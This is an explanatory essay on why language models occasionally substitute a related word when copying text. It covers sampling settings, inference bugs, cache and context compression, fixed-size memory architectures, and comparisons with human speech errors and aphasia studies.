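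Small risks add up over a long text. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting each token wrong and copies 5,000 tokens, which is several thousand English words. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.9999^5000 ≈ 39%

With a chance of one in 100,000 per token, it would be about 5%.

In practice, the risk is probably spread much less evenly across tokens, because most margins are large. If 4,990 of the tokens had a margin of 15 and the other ten had a margin of 3, the chance of at least one slip at temperature 1 would again be about 39%, nearly all of it from those ten tokens. At temperature 0.7, it would fall to about 13%. The few smallest margins are therefore a better guide to a copy's reliability than the average margin.

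#### What happened when the temperature changed

Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of zero for their main tests, then repeated some of them with Qwen3-8B at 0.7. They ran contracts, scientific articles and code three times each with two sampling settings, for a total of 18 runs. The number of exact matches in each run was within two of the original result.

The model failed about as often when the program always took its top choice, so random draws probably caused few of the errors in these tests. Many of the contract failures were probably about formatting or choosing the passage, and a lower temperature wouldn't prevent those.

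The settings also left little room for chance to do harm. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and even if each unsuitable one has a tiny probability, together they can become a real risk, so programs often remove the unlikely ones before drawing. Zhang and colleagues used two methods:

- Top-p, set to 0.9, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90%. If the source token alone has 90%, nothing else is left to draw.
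- Min-p, set to 0.05, removes every token that is less than 5% as likely as the top one.

With one serious rival and a temperature of 0.7, top-p removes the rival when the source margin is above about 1.5, and min-p removes it above about 2.1. These figures assume that the program applies the temperature first. Random sampling could therefore pick the wrong word only at tokens where the model was already close to an error.

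Other systems use looser limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, typically sets top-p to 0.99 or 0.999. At temperature 1, a single rival could then be sampled until the source margin reached about 4.6 or 6.9, respectively. With a margin of 4, the model would pick "question" about 1.8% of the time. Chance could therefore cause a larger share of the slips in a chatbot with these settings than it did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also left random strings out of this comparison.

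A particular slip is easy to investigate if the text and the model are still available. The test is to repeat the same copy several times at temperature zero. If "question" never appears, the original error probably came from the random draw, although the source margin may still have been small enough to make it possible.

### Faults in the software

Sometimes the model computes the right scores but the software still picks the wrong token. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, including one involving the step that finds the most probable tokens.

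In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the chips carried out some operations with more precise 32-bit numbers. The most probable token could therefore differ between operations, and sometimes it was dropped from consideration. Anthropic added a workaround.

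In August 2025, it rewrote this part of the software and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The change exposed a fault in a faster, approximate method of finding the top tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on how many requests the chips were processing together and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

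Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company has since switched to an exact method.

The postmortem doesn't mention copying, but such a fault could put a wrong word in a copy. Suppose "quotation" is ahead by 10 and the software drops it. The program then has to choose from the remaining words, and the most likely of these may well be a related one. The copy would then contain a near miss even though the model had scored the right word far higher.

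We could recognise this kind of error if we had the logits, because the source margin would be large instead of close to zero. The errors should also fall on all sorts of words, including ones like "the" and "of" that models hardly ever miscopy. A single "question marks" in an otherwise perfect document doesn't fit that pattern well, but one error is too few to rule out this explanation.

Another of the three faults occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in the context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. That could spoil a copy, but it wouldn't often produce a related word.

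### Getting back to the text

Once the program has picked "question", the model has to continue from a sentence that differs from the source. A head that searches for an earlier "in question" finds no match in the one-sentence style guide. The model can still usually return to the source's wording, because "marks" naturally follows "question". Heads that match the wider context or track position may also still point to "marks" in the source.

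After that, matching gets easier with every word. CopyGen measures the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source, and we can apply the same measure here (assuming that each word is one token):

| Copy so far ends in | Matching tokens |
|---|---|
| "poem in question" | 0 |
| "question marks" | 1 |
| "question marks and" | 2 |
| "question marks and the" | 3 |
| "question marks and the title" | 4 |

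"Marks" occurs only once in the source sentence, so the model can find its place again from a single matching token. In a longer document that mentions many kinds of marks, the model might need to match several words, and it could end up in a different sentence.

Anthropic gives some indirect evidence that models recover from errors like this. It says its tests missed the faults of 2025 partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". That remark is about Claude's answers in general, but recovery should be easier in copying because the model can still return to the source.

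Models sometimes comment on a wrong word instead of carrying on. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaced every "the" in a model's answer with another word, then let the model continue. When the replacement was "doormat" in an answer about the number of letters in the English alphabet, Qwen2.5-14B remarked that "doormat" seemed to be a typo by the user, then finished with "English alphabet". When it was "rowboat" in an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised as if the mistake were its own.

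These models were answering questions, not copying, and "doormat" is much harder to overlook than "question marks". When a substitution fits the sentence, the model is less likely to stop and a human reader is less likely to notice the error.

This affects which errors we see. If the model had written "italics" instead of "quotation", the next word could hardly have been "marks", and the rest of the sentence might have changed as well. A wrong word that fits before "marks" leaves the rest of the copy intact. So a single wrong word in an otherwise perfect copy is likely to be one used in similar ways to the source word, even if the model's errors as a whole are much more varied.

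## When the earlier text is no longer stored word for word

In most of the cases so far, "quotation" and its cached values were still available, even when the model attended to the wrong position or favoured the wrong word. In long conversations, and in some kinds of model, they may be missing, so the model has to rebuild some of the wording from what remains.

### Summaries of long conversations

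When an application replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, only the words that the summary quotes remain exact.

*SemanticZip* (2026) sets out the goal of this kind of compression. A zip file has to return exactly the original text, but here the restored text only has to be nearly as useful:

U(T, restored text) ≥ U(T, original text) − ε

T is the task the text is for, U measures how well the model does that task, and ε is the loss we will accept. Suppose T is to format the title of a poem. The compression has worked if the restored style guide contains "inverted commas", because the model will still format the title correctly, but it has failed if the guide contains "question marks". A user who wanted the sentence repeated word for word would count both as errors.

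*Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) lists errors in summaries, including a missing requirement, a lost "not" and an added false requirement. The paper recommends including passages of the original when it is uncertain what the summary preserves, which would also give the model exact wording to copy.

Some methods of shortening a text keep its spelling better than its meaning. One method in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) deletes spaces and the vowels inside words. When the text was cut to half its length, only 13.5% of the names survived intact, but a model that rebuilt the text recovered 76% of them. Without their inner vowels, "quotation" and "question" become "qttn" and "qstn", which differ by one letter. A model could easily confuse them because of their spelling alone.

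### Compressed caches

Even when the whole conversation fits in the window, the cached keys and values take up a lot of memory. Software can shrink the cache by discarding the entries for some tokens (eviction) or by storing every entry at lower precision (quantization).

If the software evicts the cache entry for "quotation", no attention head can find or copy that entry. Later entries may still hold some of the word's meaning, because the model computed them while "quotation" was in the cache. Quantization keeps an entry for every token but makes each key and value slightly inaccurate.

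Quantizing the cache can lower a model's score far less than evicting entries from it. In one comparison in *QEvict* (2026), a model scored 90.8 with its full cache. With a fifth of the memory, it scored 84.6 using KIVI, a quantization method, and between 2.5 and 6.4 using six eviction methods.

Eviction does less harm in other tests. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) used RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests whether models can find items planted in a long text. Qwen3-8B scored 94.7 with its full cache. Depending on the method used to choose which entries to discard, it scored 75.5 to 93.6 with half of them gone and 52.7 to 71.7 with 90% gone.

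A model can lose specific details and still give the gist. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on finding the passage that matches a description and on summarising reports. At the strongest compression with one eviction method, the score for finding passages fell from 99 to 10, while the score for summaries fell only from 31.2 to 27.6. The two scores measure different things, though, and a vague summary may share many words with a good one.

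None of these tests involves copying a passage. *KVzip* (2025) is closer to copying because it keeps the entries that most help the model reconstruct the text. It reports almost no loss in performance after evicting 70% of the entries and storing the rest in 4 bits, which reduced a cache from 16.3 to 1.2 gigabytes. Some systems can also fetch discarded entries when needed. In *Verify Before You Fetch* (2026), the best version of such a system kept 99% of the full cache's quality on average, while methods that couldn't fetch entries got much worse at high compression. So a compressed cache doesn't always lead to copying errors.

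### Passages compressed into a few vectors

Researchers have also trained models to compress a passage into a short series of vectors that replace its tokens. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, compressed passages of up to 512 tokens into 128 vectors and had Llama-7b reproduce the passages from them. The model reproduced passages of up to about 300 tokens almost perfectly. In passages of about 500 tokens, the first error typically came about 60% of the way through.

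They print one restored passage in full, the abstract of a paper about language models. These are some of the changes:

| Original | Restored |
|---|---|
| "pretrained language models" | "pretrained models" |
| "supports our understanding" | "supports our findings" |
| "The results prove" | "The experimental evidence proves" |
| "over vanilla attention" | "against vanilla attention" |
| "utilize our understanding" | "use our understanding" |

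The restored passage replaces "understanding" with "findings" and "utilize" with "use", which are near-miss substitutions. It also contains a garbled sentence in which a method of learning "behaves like us to the same extent". Most of the errors are in the second half of the passage.

Ge and colleagues then tried random text. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words match the original. Ordinary text scored 99.3 and completely random text 0.2, although models can copy random strings almost perfectly when the originals are in their context. The vectors seem to hold enough information to restore a text only when the model can predict much of it anyway.

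Later work on similar methods found related problems. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) reports that models struggled to repeat long strings exactly, and that compression was more likely to lose details that didn't fit the topic. *CompLLM* (2025) warns that its method probably gives "with" and the typo "wiht" similar vectors, so a model that restored the text might correct the typo without any sign of the change.

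### Models with a fixed-size memory

An ordinary attention layer keeps a key and a value for every token, so its cache grows with the text. Other layers keep a fixed-size block of numbers, called a state, and update it with each new token. *Priming* (2026) calls the cache an "eidetic memory" and the state a "fading memory".

Linear attention is one way to build such a state. In its simplest form, it multiplies each token's key by its value to get a grid of numbers, then adds all the grids together. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, write out what a query q then retrieves:

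output = (q · k₁) v₁ + (q · k₂) v₂ + …

Here k₁ and v₁ are the key and value of the first token, and so on. Every value whose key overlaps with the query contributes to the output. Ordinary attention applies softmax to these weights, which can give the best match nearly all the weight. Without softmax, a query meant for "quotation" may also retrieve much of "italics", since both words follow "in".

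#### How much a state can hold

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit on copying random text with a fixed-size state:

chance of an error > 1 − (number of possible states / number of possible texts)

If two texts leave the model in the same state, it will write the same copy for both, and at least one copy will be wrong. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random token takes about 15.6 bits to store. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can therefore hold about 2,000 random tokens. It could hold more tokens of English text, because English is partly predictable.

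In practice, models fell well short of this limit. Jelassi and colleagues had models copy passages of web text. The smallest Pythia model they tested, which uses ordinary attention and has 410 million parameters, did much better than the largest Mamba model, which has a fixed-size state and 2.8 billion parameters. The larger Mamba models had enough room in their states for the passages. When the researchers shuffled the words, both kinds of model did worse, but Mamba's performance dropped more. The largest Mamba copied none of the shuffled 300-token strings perfectly.

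Lindqvist and Orvieto's results suggest that training is a large part of the problem. They compared a small model that uses ordinary attention with one that uses DeltaNet, a type of linear attention. Each model had to predict every token of a repeated passage, given the correct earlier tokens. On passages of 2,048 tokens, ordinary attention got 95.4% of the tokens right and DeltaNet got 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did little better than the about 50% it got when the passage had not appeared earlier.

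After fine-tuning on copying, the same DeltaNet model got 99.8% right at 4,096 tokens with a state of the same size. But the fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on unseen text from 49.4% to 22.4%.

A partly correct copy can be misleading, because a model that has lost the source can still predict about 50% of the tokens if it has the correct words before them. Its errors will tend to fall on the words that are hardest to guess.

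#### Hybrid models

Many recent models are hybrids that combine both kinds of layer. Qwen3.5, for example, has three layers with a fixed-size state for each ordinary attention layer. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) notes that hybrids recall earlier text significantly better than models with linear attention alone.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what each part contributes. They let a hybrid model read a text, deleted either its attention cache or its fixed-size state, and then asked it a question. Their four main models never retrieved the right item from a short dictionary or list with the state alone, but did so 64% to 99% of the time with the cache alone.

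They also tried a test from research on human memory. They gave each model a list such as "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream", and asked whether the word "sleep" was in it. The table shows the percentage of times the models wrongly answered yes.

| Model | Related word, state only | Unrelated word, state only | Related word, cache only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89 | 1 | 1 |
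| Falcon-H1-3B | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99 | 18 | 60 |

In the first three models, the state seems to preserve roughly what the list was about but not which words were in it. The result for Falcon-H1-7B is less clear because it also often answered yes with only the cache. In a smaller test with the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the rate for related words was 29% with either the state or the cache alone.

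In another test, the list contained "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the question was about "sunlight". With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes 32% of the time, compared with 18% or 5% when the list contained only one of the two parts. "Question marks" could arise in a similar way if a document mentions a "question" in one place and "quotation marks" in another, and the state no longer records which words belonged together. But this was a yes-or-no test in models with part of their memory deleted, so it doesn't measure how often a hybrid would make such an error when copying.

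A hybrid normally has both parts, and *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that recall over long distances depends mostly on certain attention layers. The other layers may still matter, because *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that linear-attention layers compute the query that the attention layers use to search. A hybrid could therefore retrieve from the wrong position even though the exact text is in its cache.

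### Texts learned in training

When a model recites a famous book from its training, its only record of the text is in its weights. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gave models 50 tokens of such a text and calculated the probabilities of different continuations.

They used edit distance to decide which continuations were almost exact. Edit distance is the smallest number of tokens we would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If "quotation" and "question" are single tokens, replacing one with the other is one edit, the same as leaving out a comma. The probability mass of the near-exact continuations is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations within a given distance.

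An invented example shows how the exact text can be very unlikely while these versions are likely. Take a passage of 50 tokens, and suppose the model gives 49 of them a probability of 99.5% each. At the remaining token, the book has a semicolon, but the model gives the semicolon a probability of 0.05% and a comma 99%. If the comma doesn't affect the later tokens, the two versions have these probabilities:

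exact version: 0.995^49 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.04%

version with a comma: 0.995^49 × 0.99 ≈ 77%

Similarly, Llama 2 70B gave the exact text of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* a probability below 0.1%, but gave versions close to it at least 77.7% together. The difference was whether a space followed a dash ("money— that" or "money—that").

For 1,606 passages from the novel, the exact version had a probability below 0.1%, but near-exact versions together reached at least 0.1%. In 1,289 of these passages, the measured probability of the exact version was zero. This is partly because the method allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a passage got a probability of zero if even one of its original tokens fell outside the top 40.

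The near-exact totals are minimums because the researchers searched only for the most likely versions of each passage. A 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with up to two replaced tokens, which is too many to check.

The researchers read examples and describe the edits as changes in spelling, punctuation and minor syntax. We can't tell from this how many versions contain a wrong word and how many differ only in punctuation or hyphenation, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often models substitute related words. Some of the versions may not be errors. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from several editions, so it could be reproducing a different one correctly.

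### Why rebuilt text contains related words

A model that has only the gist of the earlier text must choose words that fit both the gist and the sentence so far, and usually several do. Suppose the gist is "the punctuation that goes around a title", and the model gives "quotation marks" a probability of 60%, "inverted commas" 30% and "speech marks" 10%. If the original said "quotation marks" and the model samples from these probabilities, it will change the wording 40% of the time. If it always picks the most likely option, it will write "quotation marks" even when the original used one of the other terms. Rebuilt text should therefore drift towards common wording, as when "utilize" became "use".

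Compression can represent different wordings the same way. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) found that the same compressed codes could decode into different words in different contexts, and that some codes seemed to stand for concepts instead of particular words.

These substitutions are weak evidence about slips that happen while the exact text is available. A model that has lost the tokens has to rely on meaning and expectation, even if the token-level account is right about ordinary copying, so synonyms in its output only confirm that the wording was missing. When the text is intact, the copying heads normally give the source word a large advantage, and we still have to explain why that advantage disappears during a slip.

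A gist vague enough to fit both "question marks" and "quotation marks" would probably be missing other details too, so we would expect other errors nearby.

### How to tell which case applies

Developers can first check whether the model's exact input included the passage. Chatbot users often can't, but a notice that the application has summarised the conversation is a strong clue that the original wording is missing. They can also paste the passage into a new conversation and ask for several copies. If the wrong word never appears in the new conversation but keeps appearing in the old one, the original wording may have been missing there. This test isn't conclusive, because the old conversation could instead have contained something distracting, such as a similar passage.

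A better test is to put a random code such as "x7Rq-0vTz" in the middle of the passage and run the whole conversation again. The model can't rebuild the code from a gist. If it returns the code correctly but still writes "question marks", at least the part of the text containing the code was available word for word. The test is less reliable if the software evicts cache entries one by one, because it might keep the code and discard "quotation".

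If a copy has only one wrong word and its names, numbers and unusual punctuation are all correct, the model probably had the exact text. Several rephrasings, especially towards the end, suggest that the model was rebuilding the text.

For a well-known text, we can ask the model for the passage in an empty conversation. If it makes the same change there, it may have learned that wording in training. We can also change an unimportant word in the source and ask for a copy. If the model restores the familiar word, its training is overriding the source, much as in the Resisting Correction test.

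Cache compression is the hardest case to check from outside, because the company that runs the model controls the cache settings. Anyone running an open model can repeat the copy with an uncompressed cache and compare the source margins at "quotation". If the margin is large with the uncompressed cache and close to zero with the compressed one, that suggests compression is the cause.

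## Human word slips and damaged models compared

People also tend to lose the wording of a sentence before they lose its meaning. In a 1967 experiment that showed this, the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played people recorded passages, then asked whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. Some test sentences changed only the wording, while others changed the meaning, for instance by making Galileo the writer of a letter instead of its recipient. When the test came immediately after the original sentence, people noticed both kinds of change. After another 80 syllables of the passage, they still noticed most changes in meaning but did little better than chance at noticing changes in wording.

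Mary Potter and Linda Lombardi (1990) concluded that people may rebuild a sentence from its meaning, using words still active in memory, even when they recall it soon after reading it. In their experiments, people read a sentence and a short list of words, then recalled the sentence. Sometimes the list contained a lure, such as "castle" when the sentence had "palace". People were more likely to replace "palace" with "castle" if "castle" had been in the list.

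Potter and Lombardi's lures somewhat resemble GPT-4o mini's errors in Kutomanov's experiment, where the wrong words also came from elsewhere in the material. But Kutomanov's words were random, so their meaning can't have had much effect on which wrong words the model produced. The compressed abstract in which a model replaced "utilize" with "use" is a closer match, because that model, like Potter and Lombardi's readers, no longer had access to the original text.

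### Errors of meaning, errors of form and mixed errors

Psychologists classify a speaker's wrong word by whether it resembles the intended word in meaning, sound or both. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives three wrong names for a butterfly as examples. "Moth" is an error of meaning, "buttercup" is an error of sound (called a formal error), and "dragonfly" is a mixed error.

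Fay and Cutler (1977), in *Malapropisms and the Structure of the Mental Lexicon*, studied errors of form, such as "equivocal" for "equivalent". They called these malapropisms after Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play who, unlike the speakers they studied, didn't know the right word. Fay had collected more than 2,000 speech errors, of which 397 were word substitutions. The researchers removed substitutions where the two words were related in meaning, and those that could have come from a slip of individual sounds, like "lork yibrary" for "York library" (an example from Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim's *Word Production*). That left 183 malapropisms.

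In 99% of the malapropisms, the wrong word belonged to the same grammatical category as the intended one, so nouns replaced nouns and verbs replaced verbs. The two words had the same number of syllables in 87% of the malapropisms, compared with 75% of a separate set of 79 errors of meaning. When both words had the same number of syllables, and more than one, they also had the same stress pattern in 98% of the malapropisms and 82% of the errors of meaning. Raymond and Bell later confirmed the close resemblance in sound with more than 300 examples in *Frequency effects in malpropisms*.

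Fay and Cutler argue that people use a single mental dictionary for speaking and listening, arranged by sound because listeners have to look words up by sound. A speaker starts with a meaning and follows a path to the right entry. If the speaker goes slightly wrong at the end of the path, they reach a neighbouring word that sounds similar but means something else. An error of meaning could happen earlier, when the speaker misreads part of the intended meaning.

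This theory doesn't account for mixed errors because Fay and Cutler removed every error in which the two words seemed to them related in meaning. They judged this by intuition, and it isn't always clear whether two words are related in meaning. Their published list still includes "symbolize" for "signify", which many people would call a mixed error.

They would probably also have excluded the substitution of "question marks" for "quotation marks", because both phrases name punctuation and because they left out compound nouns. "Question" and "quotation" look more alike than they sound. "Quotation" has three syllables, with stress on the second, while "question" has two, with stress on the first. The vowels after "qu" differ, and most people pronounce "tion" slightly differently in the two words. So if form contributes to this slip in a language model, spelling is a more likely reason than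 sound.

### The argument over mixed errors

Some errors would be mixed by chance, even if sound had no effect on which wrong word a speaker said. Suppose a speaker making an error of meaning could replace "butterfly" with any of 100 words, five of which also sound like it. If all 100 were equally likely, about 5% of these errors would be mixed. If 15% are mixed, sound seems to have influenced the choice.

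In *Stages in sentence production* (1981), Dell and Reich reported that wrong words were often related to the intended word in both meaning and sound. This was a problem for the theory that speakers choose a word by its meaning in one stage and deal with its sound in another, independent stage. Dell and Reich also found that slips of individual sounds tended to produce real words. They proposed that information leaks between the stages.

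Gary Dell developed this idea into an influential model of speech in 1986. It works roughly like this when someone wants to say "cat":

1. The meaning activates the word "cat" and, more weakly, words with related meanings, such as "dog" and "rat".
2. Each active word activates its sounds. "Cat" activates a "k", a vowel and a "t".
3. The sounds send some activation back to every word that contains them. "Rat" gets extra activation because it shares two sounds with "cat", but "dog" doesn't.
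4. The most active word wins. This is normally "cat", but if random variation lets another word win, "rat" has a better chance than "dog".

"Mat" also gets activation from the shared sounds, but none from the meaning. The model therefore predicts more mixed errors than we would expect if errors of meaning sounded like the intended word only by chance.

Defenders of separate stages reply that people often notice a wrong word just before they say it, and that this inner check may be more likely to miss "rat" than "dog" because "rat" is nearly right in both meaning and sound. Mixed errors would then be common in speech even if they were no more common than chance before the check. *Speech errors* (Butterworth, 1981) also gives checking a role, in a theory where several processes run in parallel.

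In the two-stage theory, as Schriefers, Meyer and Levelt (1990) describe it, errors of meaning happen in the first stage and malapropisms in the second. This leaves no obvious place for a mixed error like "oyster" for "lobster". Defenders of the theory looked for signs that a speaker about to say "sheep" activates the sounds of related words, such as "goat", and found none. Supporters of Dell's model replied that this activation might be too weak to detect. But it can't be negligible, because without it the model wouldn't produce the extra mixed errors.

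A language model doesn't normally check each word separately before writing it, so checking wouldn't explain an excess of mixed errors in its copies. But we would first have to show that there is an excess, which would take more than a single error.

### Which wrong words people say

*Back to the Future*, a more recent study, measured several influences on human slips at once. It analysed 773 substitutions from recorded conversations in which speakers said a wrong word and then corrected it. The correction shows which word they had meant to say. For each slip, a statistical model compared the wrong word with about 14,000 others to find what made a word more likely to be said by mistake.

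When speakers slipped, they were more likely to say common words and words that fitted what they had just said. They were less likely to say words far from the intended word in meaning or sound. Each effect held when the others were taken into account, so a human slip can be an error of both meaning and sound.

Words that fitted what the speaker said next were less likely to be the error. The study measures this fit as:

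fit with later words = log P(word | earlier and later words) − log P(word | earlier words)

For example, one speaker talking about the old guard of the Soviet government first said "military", then went on to say "completely roll over and disappear". These later words made "government" about 2.4 times as likely as it had been from the earlier words alone, but made "military" only about 1.3 times as likely (natural log ratios of 0.86 and 0.25).

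One possible reason is that the speakers hadn't taken enough account of what they were about to say. Another is that a clash with the planned words alerts speakers to the mistake. The study included only slips that speakers corrected, and they may not notice a wrong word that fits what comes next, so human slips like "question marks" could be more common than the collection suggests.

### Reading "canary" as "parrot"

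In picture naming and conversation, unlike in copying, speakers have to find a word that nobody has supplied. Reading aloud with deep dyslexia is closer to copying because the word is on the page, but the patient still says "parrot" for "canary". Feucht and colleagues compared deep dyslexia to the effect of disabling a model's token induction heads.

The usual explanation is that the patient can no longer turn letters directly into sounds, so they have to work out the meaning first and then find a word for it. If the meaning is imprecise, the patient may know only that the word names a kind of pet bird. They can't use the letters to rule out "parrot", even though the letters are still in view.

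Deep dyslexia is the clearest human example of the meaning-level account. If a model copied by meaning alone, we might similarly expect wrong words that don't look much like the right ones. Substituting "question marks" for "quotation marks" fits this pattern less well because the two share so many letters. However, people with deep dyslexia also misread words as others that look similar.

Researchers have long used artificial networks to study language disorders. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice damaged small networks they had built to model deep dyslexia. A network built to test a theory already contains many of that theory's assumptions. This is partly why researchers have recently turned to language models that nobody designed for this purpose.

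### Damaging a model on purpose

A stroke can cause aphasia, a loss of language ability that often makes it hard to find words. Doctors and researchers measure this with the Philadelphia Naming Test, in which a patient names 175 pictures. Researchers at the University of South Carolina gave the same test to LLaVA 1.6, a model that can take pictures as well as text as input. They damaged one of its 40 language layers at a time by changing some of the weights at random:

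new weight = old weight × (1 + random number)

The random numbers averaged zero, with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2. This noise is severe enough to change the sign of about 18% of the altered weights at the mildest level and about 31% at the strongest. The researchers also varied how much of the layer they altered, from 10% to all of it.

Yang, Guan and colleagues compared the results with the responses of 278 patients. For 79.5% of the patients, at least one way of damaging the model matched how often the patient gave each of seven kinds of response. The researchers tried 4,000 combinations of settings, with 50 random versions of each, so they had many chances to find a match. Comparisons with random data suggested that the number of attempts didn't fully explain the matches.

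The main exception was errors of form, which LLaVA made much less often than the patients did. The patients averaged 20 errors of form across 175 pictures, compared with about 7 errors of meaning and fewer than 2 mixed errors.

#### Picture by picture

A damaged model could make each kind of error as often as patients do, but on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, checked for this with 88 patients. For each kind of response, they ranked the pictures by how often the patients gave it, did the same for the model, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

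| Response | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 |
| No response | 0.42 |
| Mixed error | 0.41 |
| Invented word that sounds like the right one | 0.35 |
| Error of meaning | 0.32 |
| Error of form | 0.11 |
| Invented word that doesn't sound like the right one | 0.08 |

The last two correlations were not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted this because LLaVA has no representation of speech sounds. They argue that the result supports separate stages in people too, since a model with only the first stage produced patient-like errors only where they expected that stage to matter.

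Correlations in six of eight categories are weaker evidence than they sound, because two of the six categories are correct answers and failures to respond. The other four are kinds of error, and even their correlations are moderate. When the researchers left out failures to respond and looked for the most frequent kind of error on each picture, the model's most frequent kind never matched the patients'.

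The result for invented words that sound like the right one is also hard to explain, because patients presumably need speech sounds to produce such words. The researchers suggest that the same words are difficult for patients and LLaVA, but for different reasons. Shared difficulty could also explain part of the other correlations.

The correlation for errors of form was not always close to zero. It reached 0.27 when the researchers damaged only layer 19, not far below the overall figure of 0.32 for errors of meaning. Choosing the layer with the highest correlation out of 40 exaggerates the figure, but the two kinds of error still differ less sharply than the table suggests.

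#### Mixed errors without sounds

The researchers also measured how evenly LLaVA spread its probability across the vocabulary when it answered correctly and when it made each kind of error. A value near 0 means that a few tokens have nearly all the probability, and 1 means that every token is equally likely. Correct answers averaged 0.271, errors of meaning 0.385, mixed errors 0.388 and errors of form 0.648.

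In LLaVA, a mixed error seems to be an error of meaning in which the wrong word happens to sound like the right one. It occurs when the model has a few strong candidates, whereas errors of form tend to occur when the damage has left no word much more likely than the others.

This shows that a system can make mixed errors without Dell's feedback from sounds to words, but not that people do. That is because the argument for feedback depends on mixed errors being more common than chance would predict, and Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues say that LLaVA's were not.

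A language model might therefore write "question marks" because the two phrases are used in similar ways, not because they share letters. That wouldn't show whether the slip arose among tokens or meanings, because similar usage is compatible with both.

#### Do the errors really resemble aphasia?

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to connect LLaVA's errors to places in the brain. They used patients' data to build a statistical model that uses the kinds of error a patient makes to predict where the brain damage is, then gave it the damaged LLaVA's errors. In 67% of the picture-naming conditions, the predicted damage matched the actual damage of the five patients whose errors were most similar to LLaVA's more closely than expected by chance.

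This is limited evidence about LLaVA's internals, because the prediction uses only the proportion of each kind of error. A made-up set of proportions could pass the test if it were close enough to a real patient's. Fridriksson and colleagues say that a match doesn't mean the brain and the model work in the same way.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Roll and colleagues tested damaged language models on a set of written tasks and concluded that the models' errors were not like those of people with aphasia.

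*Language Impairment as a Lens* found that the way a model is damaged affects how closely its writing resembles that of people with aphasia. It had models tell the story of Cinderella and explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Some earlier methods of damaging models led to endless repetition or stray brackets, which experts don't see in patients. The study's own method disabled attention heads, selecting them based on whether a trained classifier labeled the resulting text aphasic. This worked in 38 of 42 cases, and experts agreed with the classifier about 90% of the time. So damaged models can write like people with aphasia, but searching for the right damage helps a great deal.

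### What a model knows about spelling

LLaVA has no speech sounds, but text still gives language models some information about the form of words, because English spelling is a fairly good guide to pronunciation. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues accept that models trained on text learn which words have similar spellings, but argue that this isn't enough to produce the errors of form that patients make. "Cough" and "dough" share four letters but sound quite different, while "read" and "write", which Schriefers and colleagues give as an example of a mixed error, start with the same sound but different letters.

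The tokenizer doesn't directly provide information about how words sound. Among the names in the picture test, words with similar tokens were no more likely than other words to sound alike.

Models learn some spelling during training, including first letters, as Feucht, Wallace and Bau found. But *Broken Tokens?* suggests that they may not have reliable access to every letter.

We can't tell from the picture tests whether a model uses this knowledge when it chooses a word, because they compared the model's errors with patterns in human speech and didn't measure whether its wrong words were spelled like the right ones.

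Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues suggest adding a component trained on speech to a model like LLaVA. They predict that the model would then make errors of form on the same pictures as the patients. If a model trained only on text did the same, that would count against their explanation.

### Naming a picture and copying a word

When LLaVA names a picture of a butterfly, the word "butterfly" isn't in its input, so an induction head has no earlier token to copy. A model could have excellent copying heads and still say "moth". The naming experiments can therefore show which words compete when a model has to find a name for a picture, but not what happens when the right word is already in its input and it copies that word wrongly.

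The undamaged LLaVA also had little in common with the patients. In the study of 278 patients it named 158 of the 175 pictures correctly, and in the study of 88 its pattern of correct answers correlated with theirs at only 0.13. A low correlation is unsurprising when a model gets most of the answers right, but it means the resemblance appeared only after the researchers damaged the model. Some of LLaVA's errors began with vision rather than language, as it had trouble recognising a ball, an iron and a rake, which the patients usually named without difficulty.

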